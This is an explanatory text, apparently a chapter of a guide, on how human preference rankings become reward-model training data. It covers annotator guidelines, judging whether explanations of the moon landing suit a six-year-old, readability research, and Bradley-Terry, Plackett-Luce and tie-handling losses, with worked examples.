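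Jin and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.701. Alpha measures agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. They argue that an explicit criterion is less ambiguous than broad values such as helpfulness. This is probably true, but the figure is weak evidence for it because they had no comparison group without criteria. They also don't say whether they calculated alpha before or after removing the samples on which annotators disagreed.

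The removal alone could make a large difference. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, asked 33 students on a graduate course to compare pairs of responses from Anthropic's data. They deliberately left "quality" undefined so that the students could interpret it themselves. Alpha was 0.40 for which response the students preferred, and 0.44 when the calculation included how strongly they preferred it. After the researchers removed the pairs with the largest disagreements, about 13% of the total, the figures rose to 0.64 and 0.72. Without those pairs, completely open instructions led to about the same alpha as *Omni-Reward*'s specific criteria. The two studies used different material and annotators, so this doesn't show that criteria make no difference.

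There is better evidence that a reward model learns to follow criteria only if its training examples include them. Jin and colleagues trained one reward model on general preferences alone and another on general preferences plus 69,000 pairs with criteria written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. On the text cases, with ties included, the first model predicted the annotators' label 54.9% of the time and the second 75.3%. The second model also had more training data, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 20 points.

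Specific criteria can also narrow the annotator's job more than a developer might want. In *LegalRewardBench* (2026), annotators with legal training write a list of requirements for a question, based on a reference answer. For questions without a checkable answer, a language model scores responses against the list, and a person verifies each resulting preference. The researchers keep only the pairs where the person agrees with the automatic preference. This makes each label easy to explain, but it discards cases where the person noticed that the automatic scores were wrong.

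### Instructions about style

Several recent guidelines also tell annotators what not to reward, since length and tone can influence a choice even when the guidelines don't list them as criteria. Annotators in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) see a reference answer and judge correctness first. They may consider length, fluency, politeness and formatting only to break ties. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) tells annotators to judge a response's content, not its presentation.

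Style criteria depend on the task. *HelpSteer3-Preference* asks annotators of code to consider whether it has enough comments and follows established conventions, because these affect how easily another programmer can read it. Annotators of responses in languages other than English should mark down any response in the wrong language. All its annotators may search the internet to check facts and may reject both responses as invalid instead of choosing the less bad one.

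It is hard to tell whether annotators follow such instructions. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) guided annotators towards the "substance" of responses, then used a language model to classify the reasons they gave for their choices. Factors close to the dataset's own criteria, such as correctness, appeared in 90.1% of the explanations, while style appeared in 5.9%. The paper interpreted this as a sign that the guidance had worked. But annotators who know they should judge substance will tend to explain their choices that way, whatever influenced them.

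*PADMÉ* (2026), which compares conversations with AI agents, tells annotators to judge only one named criterion and warns them that a conversation can fail its task and still be the better one on that criterion. The table shows how an annotator following each guideline would probably choose between E, which is accurate but difficult, and H, which is simple but false about the air.

| Guideline | What decides | Likely choice |
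|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, training data | Helpfulness first | H |
| InstructGPT, final evaluations | Truthfulness and harmlessness first, with an exception | E |
| Lambert | What the annotator personally finds more useful | Either |
| *From Feelings to Metrics* | Fit to a described user, ignoring correctness | H |
| *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* | Correctness, with style only to break ties | E |
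| *PADMÉ* | One named criterion | H for simplicity, E for accuracy |

These differences matter when developers combine datasets, as they did to create Skywork-Preference and INF-ORM-Preference, two public collections from 2024. If the datasets' guidelines differ, a reward model can learn from one annotator that H is better than E and from another that E is better than H, with nothing in the comparisons to show that the annotators were applying different criteria.

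## Judging whether an explanation is simple enough for a child

The moon landing prompt specifies a six-year-old reader, so a response is simple enough if a child of that age could understand it and learn from it what happened. Simplicity here depends on the intended reader. A sentence that suits a ten-year-old may confuse a six-year-old, while a simpler one may teach the ten-year-old nothing new.

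### Qualities that resemble simplicity

Length is an unreliable sign of whether an explanation suits a child, even though it is easier to observe, because short texts can be hard. "Apollo astronauts achieved a lunar landing" has only six words, and a six-year-old would probably struggle with most of them.

Making a text simpler can make it longer. Asthana, Rashkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs for Targeted Concept Simplification for Domain-Specific Texts*, first asked readers what made definitions from Wikipedia hard to read. Unfamiliar concepts accounted for about half of the difficulties, and readers often wanted more detail about them. People who judged rewritten definitions preferred those that explained the difficult concept to those that replaced it with easier words. Most of the readers in the first part of the study had more than a high school education, so children might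 differ. But a child who hears that astronauts wore space suits may well need another sentence about what the suits were for.

A **readability formula** estimates difficulty from features that a program can count. One of the best known, Flesch Reading Ease, gives higher scores to easier texts:

Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

The score doesn't depend on meaning or word order, so an explanation keeps its score if someone jumbles the words within each sentence. Some formulas were also developed from a narrow range of texts and readers. The Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level, for example, turns the same two counts into a school grade. Crossley, Heintz and colleagues (2022) point out in *A large-scaled corpus for assessing text readability* that it came from 18 passages in Navy training manuals and tests on about 600 enlisted sailors.

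Another shortcut is a list of the ages at which people typically learn each word. In *On the Automatic Generation and Simplification of Children's Stories*, Valentini, Weber and colleagues (2023) used such a list to check 750 stories written for young children by three models, including a later version of InstructGPT. Each prompt required five words that children usually learn between six and nine, and the researchers wanted every other word to be one that children learn earlier. None of the stories met this standard, but only about 5% of some 1,000 professional picture books did, so a strict word limit would also reject nearly all the picture books that adults read to preschoolers.

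A childish tone is also different from simplicity. In *ELI-WHY*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, write explanations for readers with different amounts of schooling. For the lowest level, GPT-4 often added phrases such as "playing in the park" or "other kids". The researchers told it to leave out ornamental words so that the explanations would differ in the knowledge they required and not just in style.

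Finally, a text can be easy because it leaves out the difficult part. In *Do Text Simplification Systems Preserve Meaning?*, Agrawal and Carpuat (2023) gave people comprehension questions about texts that automatic systems had simplified. Even for the best system trained on examples, people marked at least 14% of the questions as unanswerable from the simplified text. InstructGPT's sentence about the moon has a similar weakness because it leaves out the landing.

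### How simplicity entered InstructGPT's rankings

InstructGPT's annotators had no field for simplicity, so an explanation's simplicity could affect its ranking only through the instruction about clear language, the field about constraints in the prompt, or the annotator's overall preference.

More than a quarter of the prompts in the reward model's data contained an explicit constraint, not counting safety constraints, and OpenAI's list of typical prompts includes "Summarize this for a second-grade student". The moon landing prompt constrains both the reader's age and the response's length, but an annotator who marked a response as breaking a constraint didn't record which one.

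The published moon landing responses don't show how much simplicity mattered to annotators, because only the winner answers the prompt. An annotator who overlooked the phrase "to a 6 year old" could have ranked them the same way. Testing whether annotators prefer simpler responses requires a set in which every response answers the prompt.

### Four responses that all answer the prompt

The following four responses all describe the landing:

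- J, plain and accurate: "Three astronauts flew to the moon in a big rocket. Two of them landed and walked around in space suits. They picked up some rocks, and then all three flew home."
- K, plain but false: "Three astronauts flew to the moon in a big rocket. Two of them landed and walked around in space suits. Then they had to fly home fast, because the moon is gone in the day."
- L, accurate but too technical: "The Apollo spacecraft entered lunar orbit. Two astronauts descended to the surface in a landing module and collected geological samples. They then rejoined their colleague and returned to Earth."
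- M, plain but long: "Long ago, some people wanted to visit the moon. The moon is very far away, so they built a very big rocket. Three astronauts sat at the top. The rocket flew up with flames coming out of the bottom. After four days, two of them landed on the moon in a small ship with legs. The other one stayed up in the big ship and flew around the moon. The two on the moon wore space suits, because there is no air there. They walked, hopped, picked up rocks and put up a flag. Then they flew back up to their friend. All three came home and splashed down in the sea."

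Flesch's formula gives these results:

| Response | Words | Words per sentence | Syllables per word | Reading Ease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 31 | 10.3 | 1.16 | 98 |
| K | 35 | 11.7 | 1.17 | 96 |
| L | 29 | 9.7 | 1.79 | 45 |
| M | 112 | 11.2 | 1.16 | 97 |

L scores much lower than the others because of its long words, although its sentences are the shortest on average. J, K and M score almost the same, even though K is false and M is more than three times as long as J.

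A reasonable ranking is J > M > L > K. J comes first because it is true, is only a few sentences long, and uses words that most six-year-olds hear often. Its hardest word is probably "astronauts". The formula penalizes J for the word's three syllables, but many children know it from picture books.

M is also true and easy to follow, and it explains more than J, including why the astronauts needed suits. However, it is ten sentences long, and the user asked for only a few. It still ranks above L because a parent could read part of M aloud as written, but would have to reword most of L.

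L is the right length but would probably mean little to a six-year-old. K comes last because a child would understand it and believe something false. The mistake is also important to K's explanation, in which the astronauts went home because the moon disappeared.

Careful annotators could disagree with much of this order. One who imagines a bedtime story might put M first and treat "a few sentences" as a loose request. One who checks constraints strictly might rank M and L equal, because M is too long and L doesn't suit the reader's age. An annotator who puts helpfulness above truthfulness, as in InstructGPT's training data, might swap L and K, because K gets most of the story right and L may teach the child nothing. An annotator who doesn't notice the mistake in K might rank it level with J. Putting L above J is much harder to justify for this prompt.

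Comparing J with L also provides the best evidence about simplicity, because they differ mainly in how hard the words are. Both are true, about equally long, and cover mostly the same events. A preference for J over K mainly reflects accuracy, and a preference for J over M mainly reflects length.

### How well adults recognise a reading level

Joshi and colleagues tested whether GPT-4's explanations suited the readers it wrote them for. GPT-4 answered each of 400 "why" questions three times, once for a reader with an elementary school education, once for one with a high school education and once for one with a doctorate in the subject. Participants, acting as educators, read a question and one explanation without knowing its intended level, then chose the level it suited. Three people judged each explanation, and the researchers used the majority's choice.

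The choice matched the intended level for about 50% of GPT-4's explanations, compared with about 33% expected from guessing among three levels. Participants placed most explanations at high school level. For example, GPT-4's elementary explanation of blood types used the words "molecules" and "antigens", and most participants judged it suitable for high school.

For comparison, the researchers gathered explanations from the web for 40 of the questions, using the forum "Explain Like I'm Five" for the elementary level, blogs and general web pages for high school, and research papers for the graduate level. Participants' judgements matched the intended level in 79% of cases. The gap between this result and GPT-4's probably exaggerates how much better people are at writing for a given level, because two researchers carefully selected each explanation and a passage from a research paper is easy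 to recognise as advanced. But the result suggests that adults can tell the levels apart when the texts differ clearly, so poor judgement by the participants is unlikely to explain all of GPT-4's mismatches.

The study's levels make it look more relevant to children than it is. All the participants were adults in the United States, and the imagined readers were adults too. The prompt for the lowest level described "someone who holds a basic american elementary school education", not a child. An adult with little schooling may know a great deal about work, travel and machines that a six-year-old doesn't.

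In a second study, adults reported whether an explanation introduced something new to them and, if so, whether it connected with something they already knew. By this measure, the explanations from the web were informative about 20% more often than GPT-4's, in relative terms. The difference was largest for people with more education, while those with the least schooling often found GPT-4's explanations informative. This method comes closer to asking the intended reader, but it relied on participants' own reports and didn't test what they had understood.

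Adults may find it easier to order several texts by reading level than to assign a level to one. Hsu, Feldhus and Hakimov (2024), in *Free-text Rationale Generation under Readability Level Control*, asked five annotators to score 200 explanations that models had written for sixth grade, middle school, high school or college readers. They identified the requested level only 23.7% of the time, which is close to chance, as was their agreement with each other.

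A more recent study, *Classroom AI* (Oh, Whang and colleagues, 2026), had a very different result. Participants put six answers to the same question in order of level, with each answer written for a different level from grades 1–2 to college. Their orders matched the intended one well, with a Kendall's tau of 0.76, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Seeing the answers together probably helped, but the texts also differed more than in Hsu and colleagues' study. Hsu and colleagues had only asked models for a particular level, while *Classroom AI* trained a separate version of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for each one.

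In Oh and colleagues' study, trained models reached the intended level 35.64 percentage points more often than prompted models. However, the researchers used the same seven readability formulas to select the training texts and to measure success, so some of this gain follows from the method. The gains were similar on a formula they had not used for selection, but it too measures only word and sentence length.

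The participants, most of them university students, noticed that a concept can be too hard for children even when the explanation is clear, which the formulas missed. One gave a clear explanation of a technical part of computer networking the lowest possible mark for comprehensibility because young pupils would struggle with the concept. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't fully deal with difficult concepts. The moon landing is an easier concept, since most children can imagine a journey, but an explanation of orbits would have the same problem even if it used short words.

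### What adults go by, and how well machines match them

The participants in ELI-WHY also had to give reasons for their choices. *Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) sorted the reasons given for 90 explanations, 30 at each level. Wording was the most common reason. One participant, for example, wrote that a word was too advanced for elementary school. Participants mentioned examples and analogies mainly to justify choosing the elementary level. For the higher levels, they more often cited the stage of school or university at which people study the topic.

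An analogy only helps a reader who knows the thing used for comparison. GPT-4 compared the folds of the brain to extra circuits on a computer chip, and one participant objected that this required knowledge of electronics. Annotators who associate analogies with children might therefore reward a comparison that a six-year-old would not understand.

The largest set of human judgements in this area is the CommonLit Ease of Readability (CLEAR) corpus, which Crossley and colleagues built from 4,724 excerpts of books and articles. Teachers saw two excerpts side by side and chose the one that "would be easier for a student to understand". About 1,200 teachers judged roughly 100 pairs each. The researchers removed those who worked too fast or whose choices looked mechanical, such as always alternating between left and right. This left 1,116 teachers and 111,347 judgements, from which the researchers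 calculated a score for each excerpt.

To check the scores, Crossley and colleagues randomly split the judgements in half and scored the excerpts separately from each half. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.63, so the teachers agreed a good deal, but their choices were also very noisy. Existing readability formulas explained only 23% to 34% of the variation in the full scores. A new formula with 28 features, including how common and concrete the words were, explained about half.

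CLEAR has two limitations as a guide to the moon landing prompt. Its excerpts were meant for grades 3 to 12, so even the youngest intended readers were about two years older than the child in the prompt. Also, the question teachers answered mentioned only "a student", without a grade. A teacher of eight-year-olds and a teacher of seventeen-year-olds may have pictured different readers, and the scores combine their ratings. Crossley and colleagues caution that such judgements are subjective and probably contain errors. Even so, Learning Commons' *Student-facing Text* adds expert ratings to some of the CLEAR excerpts and serves as a benchmark for tools that assess AI-written texts for students.

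Belem and colleagues compared formulas, simple counts and AI judges on CLEAR and four other datasets. The AI judges were versions of one prompted model, Llama-3.3-70B. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the dataset's difficulty levels or scores, again as Kendall's tau and ignoring the sign.

| Dataset | Flesch Reading Ease | Number of difficult words | AI judge without examples |
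|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of scientific papers | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| CLEAR | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| ELI-WHY, GPT-4's explanations | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| ELI-WHY, explanations from the web | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| School science texts | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

The AI judge did best in every row, and a simple count of difficult words did better than Flesch's formula in three of the five. But not all these datasets contain judgements by readers or teachers. An expert writer set the levels of the scientific summaries, and the school science texts have the grade they were written for. An AI judge that closely matches adults' opinions will also tend to repeat any mistakes those adults make about children.

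Length complicates these comparisons. Word count alone correlated at 0.46 with the level participants chose for GPT-4's explanations, but at only 0.15 for explanations from the web. GPT-4 wrote longer explanations for more educated readers, so participants may have judged the content correctly, or they may have taken length as a sign of difficulty. If they relied on length, they would probably consider M harder than it is.

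### From adults' rankings to a child's understanding

Suppose that several adults rank J as the simplest of the four responses. To conclude that a six-year-old would understand it, one has to accept the following premises:

1. The adults ranked the responses by simplicity, not by overall quality.
2. They judged for the child and not by their own taste.
3. They know what a six-year-old can understand.
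4. The simplest response in the set is simple enough.
5. A child who can follow the words will also understand what happened.

InstructGPT's rankings don't satisfy the first premise because they record overall preference. CLEAR's judgements are better in this respect because the teachers had to consider only how easy the text would be to understand.

An adult may personally prefer harder explanations. *Explainable agency* (Blom, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on whether people prefer simple or complex explanations and concludes that it depends on the context. In one study it describes, people rated explanations from Wikipedia, a website about how things work and "Explain Like I'm Five". They gave higher ratings to longer explanations and to those with more causes. An adult choosing between M and J may therefore prefer M for reasons unrelated to the child.

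The third premise is doubtful even for adults who know the child. In *Teachers' monitoring of students' text comprehension* (2018), Engelen, Camp and colleagues tested 14 Dutch teachers on their own sixth-grade classes. The pupils read six texts of about 300 words and answered five questions on each. Their teachers, who had the texts and questions, then predicted each pupil's score on each text. The average correlation between a teacher's predictions for one pupil and that pupil's scores was −0.02, no better than chance. The pupils' predictions of their own scores were slightly better, at 0.10.

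Earlier studies had found that teachers judge fairly accurately which pupils perform better overall, but the Dutch teachers couldn't tell which texts a particular pupil had understood better. The test was difficult because all six texts suited the grade and five questions couldn't measure comprehension reliably. Telling J from L should be far easier, so the result is a better reason to doubt close judgements, such as whether a child would get more from J or from M.

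Research cited in *Does the public know what researchers know?* shows that adults also tend to underestimate children's abilities. Adults are more accurate about abilities they can observe directly, such as the words a child says, than about those they can't, such as memory span. Annotators may therefore be right that L's vocabulary is too hard but wrong about whether a six-year-old could follow M to the end.

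A ranking shows only the order of the responses, so it can't support the fourth premise by itself. L would be the simplest response in a set of research papers. Similarly, in ELI-WHY, GPT-4's elementary explanations were easier than its high school ones by Flesch's formula, with average scores of 54 and 46, but participants still placed many of them at high school level. J scores 98 by the same formula. Annotators have to judge a response against a fixed standard, as well as against the alternatives, to find out whether it is simple enough.

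The fifth premise concerns what the child takes away. A child might know every word in J and still imagine that the moon is just above the clouds. Liking a text is also weak evidence of understanding it. *Digital Comprehensibility Assessment of Simplified Texts among Persons with Intellectual Disabilities* (2024) describes an earlier study in which people with Down syndrome responded positively to simplified texts, but their comprehension did not differ significantly between versions. It also notes that most evaluations of simplified texts test them on people outside the intended group, although different groups find different things difficult.

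A more direct test would be to randomly assign six-year-olds to hear J or L, then ask them how the astronauts travelled, whether all three walked on the moon and what they collected. Studies like this are less common than other evaluations, according to *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025). They would be too slow for every pair in a preference dataset, but a developer could run one on a small sample of pairs to check whether the annotators' choices predict what children understand.

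### Pairs that teach simplicity only when the user wants it

If every prompt in a preference dataset asked for an explanation for a child, J would always beat L. A reward model trained on this data could learn that plain words are better for everyone. To prevent this, the dataset needs the same responses with prompts for other readers:

| Prompt | Pair | Preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences. | J and L | J |
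| Explain the moon landing to an engineer in a few sentences. | J and L | L |
| My daughter just started first grade and wants to know how people got to the moon. | J and L | J |
| Explain the moon landing to an engineer in a few sentences. | J and K | J |
| Tell a 6 year old about the moon landing in about ten sentences. | J and M | M |

The first two rows matter most. A reward model can fit both only if the value it gives plain words depends on the prompt. If its score were instead the sum of one number that depended only on the prompt and another that depended only on the response, the first number would cancel out when two responses to the same prompt were compared. J would then beat L for every reader or for none.

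The reward model can learn from the fourth row that accuracy matters for an engineer as well as for a child, and from the fifth that a longer response can be better when the user asks for one. If the dataset contained only the original prompt, the model might learn from J's win over M that short responses are always better.

Users don't always state the child's age, so the third row mentions first grade instead. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), a study of how suitable models' responses are for children, compared prompts that stated an age with prompts that contained only indirect cues or none. Indirect cues raised scores by an average of 0.89 points over no cue, and a stated age raised them by 1.67. Gemini and Gemma-4-31B responded strongly to indirect cues, while smaller Llama models improved only modestly.

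Models can also simplify without being asked. Joshi and colleagues found that the questions for which GPT-4's high school or graduate explanations seemed elementary to participants were more like those on "Explain Like I'm Five" than the other questions were. They suggest that GPT-4 had come to associate such questions with simple answers. The moon landing could easily be a topic of this kind. The prompts for adult readers should therefore include subjects that children often ask about, such as dinosaurs and the colour of the sky, so that the reward model doesn't learn to infer the reader's age from the topic.

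## How a ranking becomes training data for a reward model

A reward model gives each response a score, but an annotator's ranking contains no scores. Developers therefore calculate a **loss**, a number that measures how badly the model's scores fit the annotator's order, and training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce it. The usual method splits each ranking into comparisons and calculates a loss for each comparison.

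### Counting the comparisons

A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, because each response pairs with the K − 1 others and multiplying K by K − 1 counts every pair twice. Four responses give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. Ouyang and colleagues had rankings for 33,207 training prompts, or about 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs, including ties.

In the moon landing ranking, D > C > A = B, one of the six pairs is a tie. Ouyang and colleagues dropped ties, so five comparisons remain.

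### The Bradley-Terry model and the InstructGPT loss

The **Bradley-Terry model**, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives each item a positive strength p. The probability that item i beats item j is i's share of their combined strength:

P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

An item with twice the strength of another therefore wins two times out of three. Reward models produce scores that can also be negative, so developers treat the score r as the logarithm of the strength. The formula then becomes:

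P(i beats j) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Score differences of 0, 1 and 3 give probabilities of 0.5, 0.73 and 0.95. Under this model, annotators choose almost at random between responses with similar scores and rarely pick the lower-scored one when the gap is large.

The loss for one comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. If that probability was 0.99, the loss is 0.01. If it was 0.01, the loss is 4.6, so confident mistakes cost far more than hesitant ones. For one prompt, the InstructGPT loss is:

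loss(θ) = −[1 / (K(K − 1)/2)] × Σ log σ(rθ(x, w) − rθ(x, l))

- x is the prompt, w is the response that the annotator preferred (the winner), and l is the other response (the loser).
- θ stands for all the parameters of the reward model, and rθ(x, w) is the score that the model with those parameters gives to response w.
- Σ adds up the results for all comparisons from the prompt.
- K is the number of responses in the ranking, so the fraction in front divides the sum by the number of pairs.

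Training averages this loss over many prompts. Without the division, prompts with more responses would have more influence because they produce more pairs (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). A prompt with nine responses would count about six times as much as one with four.

### The moon landing ranking, worked through

Suppose that a partly trained reward model gives D a score of 2, C a score of 1, and A and B a score of −1 each. These scores are in the right order, but the loss is not zero:

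| Comparison | Score difference | Probability of the annotator's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| D over C | 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| D over A | 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 |
| D over B | 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 |
| C over A | 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 |
| C over B | 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 |

The five losses add up to about 0.66. Dividing by six pairs, as in the formula, gives 0.11, and dividing by the five left after dropping the tie gives 0.13. Nearly half of the sum comes from D over C, where the scores are closest.

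Suppose the annotator had put C first, perhaps because they prefer facts about the moon, so that the ranking is C > D > A = B. The scores and four of the five comparisons stay the same. But the model gave C over D a probability of only 0.269, so the loss for that pair rises from 0.313 to 1.313 and the sum from 0.66 to 1.66. Reversing a comparison always adds the score difference, here 1, to its loss.

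The swap also changes what the model learns. For each comparison, training pushes the two scores apart with a strength equal to the probability that the model gave to the wrong outcome. With the original ranking, D's win pushes C down by 0.27 while C's wins over A and B push it up by 0.24, so C's score hardly moves. After the swap, C's win over D pushes it up by 0.73, for a total upward push of 0.97. Training changes parameters that affect every response, so other texts that resemble C will probably score higher too.

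A single ranking doesn't determine how far apart the scores should be. Doubling all four scores in the example would reduce the sum from 0.66 to 0.17, and doubling them again would reduce it further. The gaps between scores stay limited because annotators sometimes prefer responses like C to responses like D in other data, and because training stops. If developers train for too long on the same rankings, the model can assign very high probabilities to preferences that appear only once in the data.

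### Why comparisons from one ranking stay together

A ranking of four responses gives six pairwise comparisons. Six independent yes-or-no answers could come out in 64 ways, which is 6 bits of information, but four responses have only 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 strict orders, or about 4.6 bits. The other 40 combinations contain a cycle, which no ranking can produce. With nine responses, the 36 comparisons carry at most 18.5 bits, about half of what 36 independent answers could carry.

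The five comparisons from the moon landing ranking overlap. D beats C, and C beats both A and B, so D must also beat A and B. The first three comparisons are therefore enough to reconstruct the ranking. All five also depend on the same annotator's reading of the same prompt, so if that annotator misunderstood the request, several may be wrong together.

When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all comparisons into one dataset and treated each as a separate example, the reward model overfit in a single pass, learning details of the training responses that didn't help it predict preferences on new ones. They point out that each response in a ranking of K would then contribute to as many as K − 1 separate updates of the model, or eight for a ranking of nine. Shuffling had much the same effect as going through the data more than once, which also made their reward models overfit quickly.

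They solved this by putting all the comparisons from each prompt into a single batch element, so that the model learns from them in one update. Each batch contained 64 prompts and up to 2,304 comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues report that the overfitting disappeared and that predictions on new data became much more accurate, but they give no figures for the difference.

Grouping also saves computation. The reward model scores each response once, and the program then compares every pair of scores, so nine responses need nine runs of the model. Ouyang and colleagues count 36 runs without grouping, one per comparison, but the number would be 72 if the model processed both responses again for each comparison.

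Grouping the comparisons doesn't make them independent. The loss still counts D over A as separate evidence, although it follows from the other comparisons. A different formula avoids this by treating the whole ranking as one observation.

### Scoring the whole order at once

The **Plackett-Luce model**, named after Robin Plackett and Duncan Luce, describes a ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best response from the full set, then the best of those that remain, and so on until one is left. At each step, a response's chance of being picked is its share of the remaining strength:

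P(order) = ∏ exp(rₖ) / (exp(rₖ) + exp(rₖ₊₁) + … + exp(r_K))

Here rₖ is the score of the response in place k, exp(r) means e to the power r, and ∏ means multiplying the terms for places 1 to K. With two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry model. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) notes that adding the same number to every score still changes nothing.

With the scores from the example, the strengths are 7.39 for D, 2.72 for C, and 0.37 each for A and B. The probability that D comes first is 7.39 / 10.84, or 0.68. The probability that C comes first among the remaining three is 2.72 / 3.45, or 0.79. Multiplying the two gives about 0.54 for D first and C second. The model doesn't allow ties, so it would split this probability equally between D > C > A > B and D > C > B > A. The annotator expressed no preference between A and B, so the simplest solution is to leave out the last choice and use 0.54.

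The corresponding loss is −log 0.54, or 0.62, which is close to the pairwise sum of 0.66. If the annotator had put C before D, the probability would be 0.23 and the loss 1.48. For this ranking, the swap affects the loss in much the same way under both methods.

Multiplying the five Bradley-Terry probabilities gives 0.51, but this isn't the probability of the ranking. The product treats the comparisons as separate answers, so some of the total probability goes to combinations with cycles. The 0.54 is the ranking's probability among the orders an annotator could give.

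### Does the choice of loss matter?

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that the pairwise and whole-order losses both approach the correct scores as the data grow, but that estimates from the whole-order loss eventually vary less. Their proof assumes that annotators' rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model and that the score is a weighted sum of fixed features of the text. Neither assumption quite holds for InstructGPT, whose training also changed the features.

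Khetan and Oh (2016) found in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* that splitting rankings into pairs and weighting all pairs equally can lead to wrong estimates however much data there is, because it ignores the dependence between pairs. Their remedy is to weight the pairs differently depending on which comparisons the data contain. Their finding is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' proof, which assumes that every annotator gives a complete strict order. InstructGPT's rankings don't meet that assumption because they included ties, which the developers dropped.

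It also isn't obvious that longer rankings help. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (Lee, Yi and Oh, 2025) reports that earlier mathematical guarantees failed to improve with longer rankings and sometimes got worse. It proves that longer rankings can reduce the amount of data needed if the learner chooses informative items to rank. But *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) reports experiments in which splitting the same rankings into pairs was faster and performed better than the whole-order method.

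Katkuri and colleagues ran the most direct recent test, although it used robots instead of text. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, ranked three, four or five images of a simulated robot arm by how close the arm was to finishing its task. The researchers trained reward models with the whole-order loss and the pairwise loss on rankings collected in the same way, then used those reward models to train the robot. The table shows the average success rate over five runs, in percent, with the whole-order loss first.

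| Task | Three images | Four images | Five images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 74 and 83 | 86 and 84 | 81 and 89 |
| Close a door | 40 and 44 | 48 and 52 | 54 and 47 |
| Press a button | 22 and 36 | 41 and 45 | 26 and 7 |

The pairwise loss did better in six of the nine cells. Only the difference for the button, 26% against 7%, was statistically significant before correcting for the number of tests (p = 0.045), and it was not significant afterward (p = 0.405). But results varied so much between runs that the study could easily have missed a moderate advantage for either loss.

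Another option is to train the reward model only on which response ranked first. In the moon landing example, the loss is then −log 0.68, or 0.38, for D's first place, and the order of C, A and B adds nothing. In *You Only Judge Once*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared this method with the Plackett-Luce loss in a reward model for images and video. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 64.8% when the model learned only which response was best and 63.8% when it learned the whole order. They suggest that it is more useful for the model to learn which response is best.

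A difference of one percentage point is weak evidence for that. The losses are identical when an example has two responses, and only 35% of the examples in the full training set had more than two. The same study reports a much larger gap between the model that reached 64.8% and a Bradley-Terry model that reached 54.0%. That gap can't be attributed to the loss, because the Bradley-Terry model scored each response on its own while the other model read all of them together.

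*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) trained Qwen3 language models on rankings from a reward model. Using four responses instead of two didn't consistently help until the researchers changed the loss to allow for errors in the ranking. According to the paper, ranking four responses requires finer distinctions, which the reward model often gets wrong. People ranking similar responses may have the same difficulty.

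None of these studies is a clean test on people's rankings of text, but on current evidence developers probably lose little by splitting rankings into pairs, provided they keep the pairs from each prompt together. Some developers have used the whole order successfully. Lambert mentions, for example, the Starling models, which were trained with a Plackett-Luce loss.

### What to do with ties

Ouyang and colleagues dropped the tie between A and B, which discarded the annotator's judgement that the two were equally bad. The remaining data doesn't directly train the reward model to give them similar scores. Dropping ties also leaves only pairs with a clear preference, so the model may overestimate how often annotators would prefer one response to another.

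A simple alternative is to count a tie as half a win for each response. Earlier work on ranking chatbots did this, according to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024). The loss for A and B is then lowest when their scores are equal. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) lists a third policy, which gives each side a full win. The loss is still lowest at equal scores, but the tie has twice the weight.

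Two extensions of the Bradley-Terry model treat a tie as a possible outcome with its own probability. The Rao-Kupper model, from 1967, requires a response to win by a margin:

P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + νpⱼ)

The number ν is at least 1, and larger values make ties more common. The probability of a tie is what remains after subtracting the probabilities of both possible wins from 1. In Davidson's 1970 model, the probability of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two strengths, √(pᵢpⱼ), multiplied by a constant that sets how common ties are.

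In both models, ties become less likely as the difference in scores grows, but at different rates. The table uses the scores from the example, with each model's constant set so that two responses with equal scores tie a third of the time.

| Pair | Score difference | Tie probability, Rao-Kupper | Tie probability, Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 33% | 33% |
| D and C | 1 | 27% | 31% |
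| C and A | 2 | 15% | 24% |
| D and A | 3 | 7% | 18% |

An 18% chance of a tie between D and A seems high, given that D explains the landing and A doesn't mention it. However, *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) points out that Davidson's model, unlike Rao and Kupper's, keeps the odds of a win equal to the ratio of the strengths among pairs that don't tie, as in the original Bradley-Terry model. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) extends Davidson's approach to choices among more than two items, so it could represent the tie at the end of the moon landing ranking.

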